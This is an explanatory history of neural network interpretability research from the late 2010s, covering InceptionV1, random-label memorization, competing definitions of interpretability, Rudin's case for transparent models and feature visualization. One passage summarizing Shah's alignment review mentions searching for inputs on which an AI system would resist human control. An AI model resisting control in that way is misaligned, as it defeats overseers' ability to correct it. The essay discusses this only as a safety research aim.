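# Neural network interpretability in the late 2010s and its consequences for AI safety

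## Trained networks and why their workings were unknown

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by a long series of multiplications and additions. Many of the numbers in that calculation are weights, which no person chooses. Instead, a programmer writes a training procedure that adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The result is often a program that works well but that nobody, including its makers, can explain. Interpretability is the field that studies how such programs arrive at their outputs, although its researchers have never quite agreed on what a finished explanation would look like. The question became pressing in the second half of the 2010s because networks had overtaken hand-written software at recognizing images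 and translating text, and anyone who wanted to rely on them had to judge a program whose logic nobody had written down.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which holds a single number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, the last holds the output, and each "hidden" neuron in between gets its activation from the layer before it. The computer multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function g to the sum. For incoming values y₁, y₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b, the activation is g(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b). Without g, a hundred layers could compute only what one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

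By 2015 the usual choice for g was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, with ReLU(x) = max(0, x). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers adopted it because it made training faster. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017, first published in 2012) found that a four-layer network reached the same training error six times faster with ReLUs than with an older, S-shaped function.

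Training usually means gradient descent. The weights start as small random numbers. The computer runs the training examples through the network and measures the total error, for instance E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is an actual output and d the desired one. For every weight w, it then calculates the derivative ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error would change if that weight rose slightly. It changes the weight by a small step in the opposite direction, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the step size, and repeats the cycle, many thousands of times for a large network. In the common "stochastic" version, each step uses only a few examples. Backpropagation made this method practical for networks with hidden layers. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described it as a backward pass that carries the derivatives from the output layer down to the input.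 The programmer picks the layers, the error measure, the examples and the step size, but writes no instructions about fur or wheels.

### From four weights to several million

Some networks are small enough to understand by reading their weights and biases. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its weights are 1 and −1 into the hidden neurons and 1 and 1 out of them, and its biases are all zero. When x is zero or more, the first hidden neuron equals x and the second is zero, so the output is x. When x is negative, the first is zero and the second equals −x, so the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value |x|; for example, inputs of 3 and −3 both give an output of 3.

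This short argument covers every number, whereas testing covers only the numbers someone tries. Suppose someone added a third hidden neuron, ReLU(x − 1,000,000). The new network would agree with |x| on every input up to a million and go wrong beyond it. Tests below a million would miss the fault, but a person who read the weights would see it at once.

The same kind of reading fails for InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that researchers later used for much of their interpretability work. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights and uses ReLUs throughout, so it is made of the same parts as the |x| network. The paper's layer-by-layer counts of parameters (weights and biases) add up to about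 6.8 million. The paper also says that InceptionV1 has twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet, the 2012 winner, which would put the total nearer 5 million. A survey, *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), rounds it to 7 million. By any of these counts InceptionV1 was small for its time, since the same survey gives 138 million for VGG-19, a contemporary network.

InceptionV1 is hard to understand partly because it has so many parameters, but also because a weight has a meaning only if the neurons at both ends of it do. A person who read one parameter a second, eight hours a day, would finish in about eight months and understand almost nothing. In the |x| network, the input was a number and each hidden neuron had a plain description, whereas in InceptionV1 only the pixels and the 1,000 class names have a known meaning from the start. One of its middle layers contains 224 neurons, each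 with 1,008 weights that connect it to 112 other neurons at nine neighbouring positions in the image. Those 112 neurons are unlabelled too, and to learn what any one of them responds to, the reader would have to follow its 512 weights back to 512 more unlabelled neurons, and so on down to the pixels.

The argument by cases fails too. Each ReLU is either at zero or above it. Two hidden neurons left two cases to check, but with n ReLUs there can be as many as 2ⁿ. In *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) counted around 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, treating each channel as one neuron because it computes the same thing at every position. That count allows up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of them may never occur, but nobody knows which ones do.

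The people who designed the network didn't understand its workings either. They reasoned about which arrangement of layers would use computing power well, and they chose the filter sizes partly for convenience. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that it was "still questionable" whether the network's quality came from the principles behind its construction.

### From Turing's learning machine to AlexNet

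The problem of not understanding a trained machine predates these networks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) disagreed with Ada Lovelace, who wrote programs for Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine in the nineteenth century and held that the machine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing estimated that programming a machine to pass for a person in conversation might take sixty workers fifty years, and proposed building a simple "child-machine" and educating it instead. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still able to predict some of what it does. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He also warned that learned processes never give complete certainty of result. Sixty-five years later,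 the builders of image classifiers were in much the same position. They could predict some of what their networks would do, but they didn't understand how the networks worked and couldn't guarantee the results.

For a while, researchers could still learn how a trained network worked by examining its weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It had two hidden neurons, and training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs. They could then explain the weights it had learned. The six weights into one hidden neuron were, in order, 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Weights at mirrored positions are equal and opposite, so a symmetrical input such as 1 0 0 0 0 1 sums to zero. The sizes are roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gives each of the eight possible left halves a different total, and only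 the mirror image on the right can cancel it. The other hidden neuron has the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetrical input therefore switches on one of the two, and that neuron suppresses the output. With a symmetrical input, both stay off because their biases are negative, and the output neuron's positive bias switches it on. Nobody had programmed this solution, but the explanation of it is as complete as the one for |x|.

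Rumelhart and colleagues' second example was a five-layer network that completed statements about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of the 104 possible statements, it got the remaining four right. Among the six hidden neurons that encoded a person, one mainly separated English from Italian, another tracked the generation and a third the branch of the family. To make the weights easier to interpret, however, the researchers had shrunk every weight slightly after each change, so that only useful ones stayed large. They also described the neurons more loosely ("primarily concerned with") than they had in the symmetry example. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out that these researchers wanted to model the brain and see whether the model could find reasonable solutions by itself. Examining the weights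 was therefore part of the experiment. Engineers who wanted programs they could follow tended to use other methods, such as decision trees.

AlexNet ended that division of labour. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, all five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the test images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. It had 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. The neuron count treats each position in the image separately, so the first layer, which has 96 channels computed at 55 × 55 positions, has 290,400 neurons. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the method, because neural networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The reviewers had a point,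 but neural networks proved more accurate, and the field moved to methods that, in the words of Krizhevsky and colleagues, "replace the programmer with a powerful general-purpose learning procedure". Bau calls 2012 an earthquake for interpretability, since the best available programs were now ones that nobody had designed to be readable.

### Networks that fit random labels

Even if nobody could read the weights, a theory of what training finds could have helped. If mathematicians could show that a network that fits its training examples must have learned the regularity behind them, a user could do without many of the details. Classical learning theory contains arguments of this kind. Roughly, if a family of models is too limited to fit arbitrary data, it can fit real data only by capturing something true about it, and will then perform about as well on new data as it did in training.

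Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image networks are limited in this sense. They used two standard datasets, CIFAR10, with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.28 million in a thousand. They replaced the label of every training image with one drawn at random, then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. A picture of a dog was now as likely to be labeled "truck" as anything else, so there was nothing to learn. The figures below are for two networks related to InceptionV1, trained without any of the usual safeguards against memorization.

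| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

The networks had memorized the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On CIFAR10, Zhang and colleagues got the same perfect fit when they replaced the images with pure noise. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, that comes to 102,352 weights, fewer than the 1,649,402 parameters in the small Inception network.

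These results undercut the standard explanations. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and random signs σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is the average, over the signs, of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) that any model h in the family can reach. A low value guarantees that test error stays near training error, but a family that can fit random labels has a value of about 1, the maximum, which provides no such guarantee. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model depends on any single example. It is a property of the training algorithm alone and ignores the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that scores 85.75 percent from the one that scores 9.78 percent.

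That left regularization, the techniques used to discourage memorization, such as penalizing large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images. With both of these, the small Inception network reached 89.05 percent accuracy on true labels, and on ImageNet the full set of techniques raised accuracy by 18 points. But the networks performed far above chance without any of them, and Inception V3 still fitted 91 percent of random ImageNet labels with two of them applied. However, a small version of AlexNet failed to fit random labels once Zhang and colleagues penalized large weights.

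Gradient descent itself may favour simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is true in one sense for linear models: if gradient descent starts from zero and fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution with the smallest weights. But on a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step that halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 percent, also raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390. They concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts its account of the generalization puzzle with the random-label experiment.

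A network trained on true labels scored 85.75 percent on images it had not seen, so it did more than memorize its training examples. But the same architecture and training program can produce two sets of weights that are both perfect on their training examples, one of which recognizes objects while the other amounts to a lookup table. Someone who wants to verify a network cannot tell from the code or the training score which of the two they have. A test on new images distinguishes them but does not show what the successful network computes.

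### The researchers and the period

A convenient starting point for the period is June 2015, when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google published *Inceptionism*, a post with images they had made by running a classifier in reverse. They remarked that "we actually understand surprisingly little of why certain models work". The images became popular as DeepDream, and the research continued at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and in the online journal *Distill*, which Chris Olah co-founded. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) still described the aim as finding out how neural networks "do what they do". Olah then led OpenAI's Clarity team. The period ends with the team's publication of *Zoom In* on March 10, 2020, in which Schubert, Goh and colleagues, including Olah, proposed to study circuits, small groups of connected neurons whose weights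 carry out a recognizable computation.

Many others worked on attribution, which scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists methods by teams under Bach (2015), Selvaraju (2016) and Sundararajan (2017), among others. The theorists also had ties to the companies. Zhang was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and did his experiments as an intern at Google Brain, with co-authors at Berkeley and DeepMind.

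Researchers made progress on reading weights directly, but slowly. In 2021, after leaving OpenAI to help start Anthropic, Olah estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters. That is less than one percent of the parameters in InceptionV1, and the largest language models by then had hundreds of billions.

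## What counted as understanding a network

Olah's estimate that somebody had carefully understood a circuit of 50,000 parameters depends on what counts as understanding one. Researchers in the late 2010s had several tests in mind and rarely said which they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and that they wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons.

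He did find that the reasons had one thing in common. A test score requires only a model's predictions and the correct answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. One of his examples is a model, described in 2015 by the machine learning researcher Rich Caruana and colleagues, that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, which matched the hospital's records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment would have given asthma patients less of the care that had kept them alive.

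### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton's main distinction was between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and "post-hoc" explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. He described three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people can prove something about what it will find, for example that it always arrives at the same solution.

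Lipton argued that large linear models and deep decision trees can be hard to understand too, so he disagreed with the many researchers who assumed that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not.

A linear model might predict a patient's risk of flu by multiplying each of 10,000 facts about the patient by a weight and adding up the results. A person who did one multiplication and addition every ten seconds would need almost 28 hours to work out a single prediction, so the model is barely simulatable despite its simple formula. It is decomposable only if all the inputs have plain meanings, and even then the weights can mislead. Lipton pointed out that the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. If people in those groups get both the vaccine and the flu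 more often, a model without those inputs will associate vaccination with a higher risk of flu.

The linear model does best on algorithmic transparency. Mathematicians understand the shape of its error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. But if the model has thousands of inputs and there are fewer patients than inputs, many different sets of weights will usually fit the data perfectly. The set that training finds then depends on the training method, as it did for the linear models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

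A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, with each result determining the next test. A tree that is 30 tests deep can have more than a billion end points (2³⁰), too many for anyone to read, but any one prediction takes at most 30 tests. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might come in two types, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. An applicant refused a loan by such a tree could check every step that led to the refusal and still not know how the tree treats applicants in general.

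Whether a decision tree is decomposable depends on its inputs. Asking whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 makes sense by itself, but asking about the brightness of one pixel doesn't. In *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Owen Shen compared the two kinds of input on images of handwritten digits. He gave one tree five measurements that people can understand, such as the width of the digit and the number of corners in its outline. It classified 33 percent of the training images correctly with three levels of questions and about 50 percent with ten. A tree that used raw pixel values reached 50 percent with only three levels, but Shen couldn't tell why training had picked those pixels.

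Decision trees also do poorly on algorithmic transparency. The usual procedures build a tree one question at a time and then prune it, which doesn't guarantee the best tree overall. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warned in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the resulting tree might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

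InceptionV1 is not simulatable, its hidden neurons have no labels, and nobody can guarantee in advance what its training will find. But the two-neuron network that computes |x| is easier to follow than the 10,000-input linear model or the 30-level tree. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature. He added that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of deep networks, and that engineering takes away the plain meanings of their weights.

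Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, saliency maps and lists of similar training examples. Lipton noted that people also explain themselves this way, without examining their own neurons. Post-hoc explanations let engineers keep their most accurate model, but they may have nothing to do with the model's calculation. In one system that Lipton described, a first model chose the moves in a game and a second explained the strategy in words. The researchers had trained the second model to reproduce human players' explanations, so its output could sound sensible whatever the reason for the first model's choice. Lipton worried that people would optimize explanations to be reassuring, much as admissions officers have used words like "leadership" to cover for discrimination.

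### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

Lipton asked researchers to say what they meant by interpretability and to show that they had achieved it, but he proposed no general way to measure it. Doshi-Velez and Kim tried to supply one in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" and observed that most evaluations of it came down to "you'll know it when you see it".

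Doshi-Velez and Kim also tried to say when an explanation is needed. They argued that machines that sort mail by postal code don't need one, because mistakes do little harm, and that aircraft collision avoidance systems don't either, because engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust them. An explanation is needed when people can't fully specify the problem. They distinguished this from ordinary uncertainty. A radar operator may not know exactly where a missile is but can calculate the margin of error, whereas nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. Safety was therefore one of their main examples.

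They proposed three kinds of evaluation.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task with the help of the explanations. For instance, researchers measure whether doctors make fewer diagnostic mistakes, ideally compared with doctors who get explanations written by people. This gives strong evidence of whether an explanation is useful, but it is expensive and applies to one task.

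A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. Researchers may ask them which of two explanations is better, or have them predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called forward simulation. Researchers may also ask them how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a measurable substitute, such as the number of rules in a model, and is only as good as the earlier experiments showing that people understand models with fewer rules.

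Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped to connect the three kinds of evaluation. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns, and each method's performance on each task in the cells. Researchers could then analyze the table statistically to find which simpler tests predict success in practice. They acknowledged that filling it would take a lot of work, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

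Later user studies gave reason for caution about the simpler tests. Shen describes one in which five explanation techniques did little to help people predict a model's behaviour. Even the explanations that participants rated most highly helped little, so asking people which explanation they prefer can give a different result from asking them to use it. In a large study at Microsoft Research, participants followed the predictions of a transparent model with few inputs about as closely as those of a black box with many. They were also worse at correcting the transparent model's mistakes, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them.

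None of the three evaluations directly measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Forward simulation comes closest, but an explanation can predict a model's outputs very well and still be wrong about how the model produces them.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin gave an example of such an explanation. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again after their release, and uses their age and criminal history but not their race. In all the datasets she had worked with, age and criminal history were correlated with race. Someone who fitted a second model to the first one's predictions could therefore reproduce many of them with a rule about race, and would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race.

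Rudin thought journalists at ProPublica had made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole decisions. They approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and inferred that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. The formula is a trade secret, so outsiders couldn't check it directly.

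Rudin's general argument is that an explanatory model can never be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the original and people could use it instead of the black box. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, users don't know which 10 percent of the explanations are wrong. An explanation can also be accurate but have too little detail to be useful. Rudin showed two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other with the evidence for a flute, and they looked almost the same.

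For decisions that can seriously harm people, she therefore wanted models that people can understand from the start. One of her examples is CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found a model with three rules in under a minute. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin pointed out that long questionnaires also lead to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of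 forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 percent in performance. The team gained far more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data. She suggested that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make companies report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

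Rudin's case is convincing for tables of data in which every column already means something. COMPAS, however, is a poor stand-in for a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin judged from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it, whereas publishing all the weights of InceptionV1 explains very little about how that network works.

No one had a fully transparent model that matched deep networks on images or language. Rudin granted that deep learning had brought "major performance gains" in computer vision, although she believed that designers could build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Even Caruana, who campaigned for intelligible models in medicine, wrote in the abstract of a 2018 talk that there is often a trade-off, and that the most accurate models, including deep networks, usually aren't very intelligible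 (Caruana, in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*). Rudin's proposed ban would not have applied to image classifiers and translation systems, because no equally accurate transparent model could replace them. People who wanted to check those systems still had to find a way to explain a black box.

### The 2017 debate

Researchers disagreed about whether machine learning needed interpretability at all. The main machine learning conference, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS, included a debate on the question in its interpretability symposium in Long Beach, California, on December 7, 2017. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017) collects the symposium's papers. The conference's listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (NeurIPS, 2017), names three of the speakers.

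Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, took the negative side. He mainly argued that testing is what counts. Regulators approve drugs on the basis of staged trials, and nobody knew how aspirin worked until about 1970, though doctors were already giving it to patients. Caruana answered with the pneumonia model, arguing that people would notice a faulty test only if they could see what the model had learned from the data.

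The two sides were partly talking about different tests. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on further records from the same hospitals, because the asthma patients in those records also survived. In a clinical trial, researchers would have let the model decide how to treat some patients, and more of those with asthma would have died. LeCun's comparison with medicine therefore supports trials in actual use, which are slow and can hurt people, rather than the accuracy scores that machine learning researchers usually reported. Caruana's model, however, had an input called asthma, so his example doesn't show that anyone could have found a similar fault in a network that reads pixels.

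Lipton criticized both camps in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), written for the same symposium. The title parodies the standard argument for interpretability, and he remarked that few of the researchers who used that argument had asked doctors what they would accept. Opponents often said that humans can't explain their decisions either. Lipton replied that it would be hard to find an opponent who never asks other people for their reasons. He thought neither camp had settled on a definition of interpretability. A linear model is simple but doesn't explain what in the world its predictions depend on, whereas a human decision-maker is complex but can often give that kind of explanation.

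### No shared standard of evidence

Two years later, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that interpretability researchers still had no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results. They compared the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which researchers struggle to be productive because they don't share a framework. They quoted Ian Goodfellow, a prominent deep learning researcher, who had said in an interview, "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions."

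"Zoom In" described two proposals for a standard and added a third. Deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, a common test that gives every method a score. Benchmarks had worked well for image recognition, where people knew the correct label for each photograph. But nobody knew the correct explanation of InceptionV1, so a benchmark for explanations would have to score something else, such as simplicity, and assume that explanations with higher scores were more likely to be correct.

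Researchers who study how people use computers preferred user studies, which can show whether an explanation helps someone. This matters if a doctor is going to rely on the explanation. But user studies can't show whether an explanation is true, because people may find a false one helpful, and a correct account of millions of weights could be too long to help anybody.

Olah and colleagues suggested using the standard of the natural sciences instead. Researchers would study a network as biologists study an organism, making claims about it that could turn out to be false. For example, someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit one of its weights. Of the three standards, only this one tests whether an explanation is true of the network. It has no real place in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, which has two kinds of evaluation that involve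 people, corresponding to user studies, and one that doesn't, corresponding to benchmarks.

Olah and colleagues admitted that a claim about a circuit is much smaller than a claim about a model's overall behaviour, which is what someone needs to judge whether a network is safe. They only hoped that researchers could eventually build the larger claims from the smaller ones. Researchers also had no agreed standard for understanding, so if a method failed a user study but still yielded accurate predictions about edited weights, they would disagree about whether it had worked.

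### Careers, journals and funding

Some of the reasons for this were social. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post based on long exchanges with Olah, Evan Hubinger wrote that universities hired and promoted machine learning researchers for conference papers, which reviewers judged mostly by whether they set a new benchmark record or, less often, proved a theorem. A paper that carefully described the function of a group of neurons would do neither. Lipton, who wrote that the field had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails", similarly complained that conferences would publish a new algorithm that its inventors called interpretable but rarely a position paper on what the claim meant.

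Olah's answer was *Distill*, a journal that Hubinger describes as a sort of adapter between the usual way of evaluating research and the kind of research Olah wanted to see. It accepted articles whose main contribution was a visualization of a network or a clearer explanation of something already known, and it supported interactive diagrams, which interpretability researchers often needed. It also had the formal features of an academic journal, so that people would take its articles seriously and cite them. But *Distill* was a small operation, and its editors put it on hiatus in July 2021. Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic then published their circuits reports on their own website.

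Researchers also argued more broadly about whether the field cared enough about understanding. At the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi of Google received the Test of Time award for an earlier paper and said in his talk that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers relied on methods that worked without knowing why they worked. LeCun published a reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, in which he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but said that inventing new methods is also an important goal and that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. That may be a good reason for a young field to reward inventors, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether to rely on an invention before there is a theory to explain it.

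Funders and lawmakers asked for explanations without saying what would count as a good one. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals for a programme named Explainable Artificial Intelligence, and the call included a chart showing more accurate types of model as less explainable. Rudin objected that the chart wasn't based on any data and had no units on its axes. She blamed the belief that more accurate models are less explainable for discouraging researchers from trying to build interpretable ones.

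The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, also increased demand for interpretability, because many people read it as giving citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Legal scholars disagreed about whether it did. Rudin noted that even if a company had to give an explanation, it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

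### Researchers who did not read each other

The researchers who might have agreed on a standard also worked in separate groups. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps. Researchers who studied language models sometimes borrowed these but relied more on probes, the geometry of activations and the behaviour of individual neurons. These researchers started a workshop called BlackboxNLP in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

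Other machine learning researchers paid less attention to language research than to vision research. At ICML, a general machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers in 2020 cited work from the leading vision conference as cited work from any of the ACL's conferences. Language researchers were already debating whether a correlation between a neuron and a concept proves anything about cause. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers who arrived later repeated these arguments.

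Researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI formed another group, and many of them didn't closely follow vision or language research. In January 2020 Rohin Shah published his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey of attempts to make AI systems do what people want. He drew on about 500 articles and linked to more than 300, but his summary has only one short paragraph on interpretability, and he wrote that he had barely touched on the subject because he hadn't been following it. He also described a plan by some safety researchers that relied on interpretability tools to reveal a system's reasoning, which would help them search for inputs on which the system would resist human control.

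Olah belonged to both communities, and a term he chose eventually added to the confusion. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace "mechanistic interpretability" to him and to the *Distill* articles on circuits that began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which had drawn much criticism by then. This was a real difference in method within vision research. But in 2021 his group turned to language models, where other researchers had been examining the insides of networks for years.

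Many newcomers followed him out of concern about AI safety, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and when they found out, some complained that it was reinventing their methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, said in 2023 that an important new paper had ignored about five years of relevant work.

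### Definitions in use by 2025

In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". In the strictest use, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. More loosely, it covers any research on a network's activations or weights. Some people use it for any work from the community around Olah and the safety forums, and others for interpretability research in general. The boundaries could be arbitrary. For example, activation patching replaces some of a network's activations to see how the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda classed this technique as mechanistic but the paper he credited for it as not mechanistic.

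In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) defined mechanistic interpretability as studying the computations inside a network and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They use "explainability" for why a system gave a certain output and "interpretability" for how it works inside, but they note that the field has no universally accepted definitions. They count methods that only observe a network as mechanistic interpretability, though the strictest of Saphra and Wiegreffe's four definitions would exclude such methods.

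They also class mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, because researchers apply it to trained networks. Lipton used that word for explanations that need not show how a model works, but the whole purpose of studying circuits is to show this. In his terms, circuit researchers are trying to make a network decomposable after training.

The field had meanwhile grown. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a large database of academic publications for "interpretable machine learning" and found four works from 2014 and 960 from 2024. But a search for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" found only 23 from 2024, partly because many researchers published on blogs or didn't use the term.

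By then there was more agreement on the goal of circuit research, which many people described as reverse engineering, but not on how much of a network someone has to explain to understand it. Some researchers wanted a complete causal account from input to output, which most early work on circuits did not provide.

The question from the 2017 debate was still open too. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts answered colleagues who believed that the best models can't be interpreted, or that engineers can do without interpretability research. He disagreed with them but conceded that safety improvements seemed to have come mostly from testing how models behave, adjusting their training and building robust software around them.

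## What individual neurons respond to

To make sense of InceptionV1's weights, researchers first had to label the neurons that the weights connect. One method, borrowed from neuroscience, is to show the network many photographs and note which ones activate a given neuron most. Researchers can also use a computer to work out how to change an image, pixel by pixel, so that the neuron responds more. This is much easier with an artificial network than with a living brain because every step of the network's calculation is known.

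### Creating an image for a neuron

In this second method, called feature visualization, the computer holds the weights fixed and changes the image, which is the reverse of training. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described how to do it well in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and published images for every channel of InceptionV1.

The researcher first chooses an objective, the number that the image should maximize. It can be the activation of a neuron at one position, or the sum of a channel's activations over all positions, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used for most of their images. It can also be the network's score for an output class, which they preferred to the probability that the network calculates from all the scores. Probabilities add up to one, so an image can raise the probability of "goldfish" just by looking less like the other classes.

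The computer then starts with an image x of random noise and calculates the objective A(x). Backpropagation, continued past the first layer to the pixels, gives the derivative ∂A/∂xᵢ for every pixel i. The computer changes each pixel by a small step, Δxᵢ = +ε ∂A/∂xᵢ, and repeats. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, whereas training uses gradient descent. Most images in the article took 2,560 steps.

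In this plain form the method fails, producing an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. The patterns seem to be related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person wouldn't notice but that make a network give a wrong answer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't fully understand where the patterns come from, but they partly blamed layers that shrink the image, for example by moving a filter two pixels at a time. Some pixels then enter into more calculations than their neighbours, which gives the derivatives a checkerboard pattern that builds up in the image with every step of the ascent.

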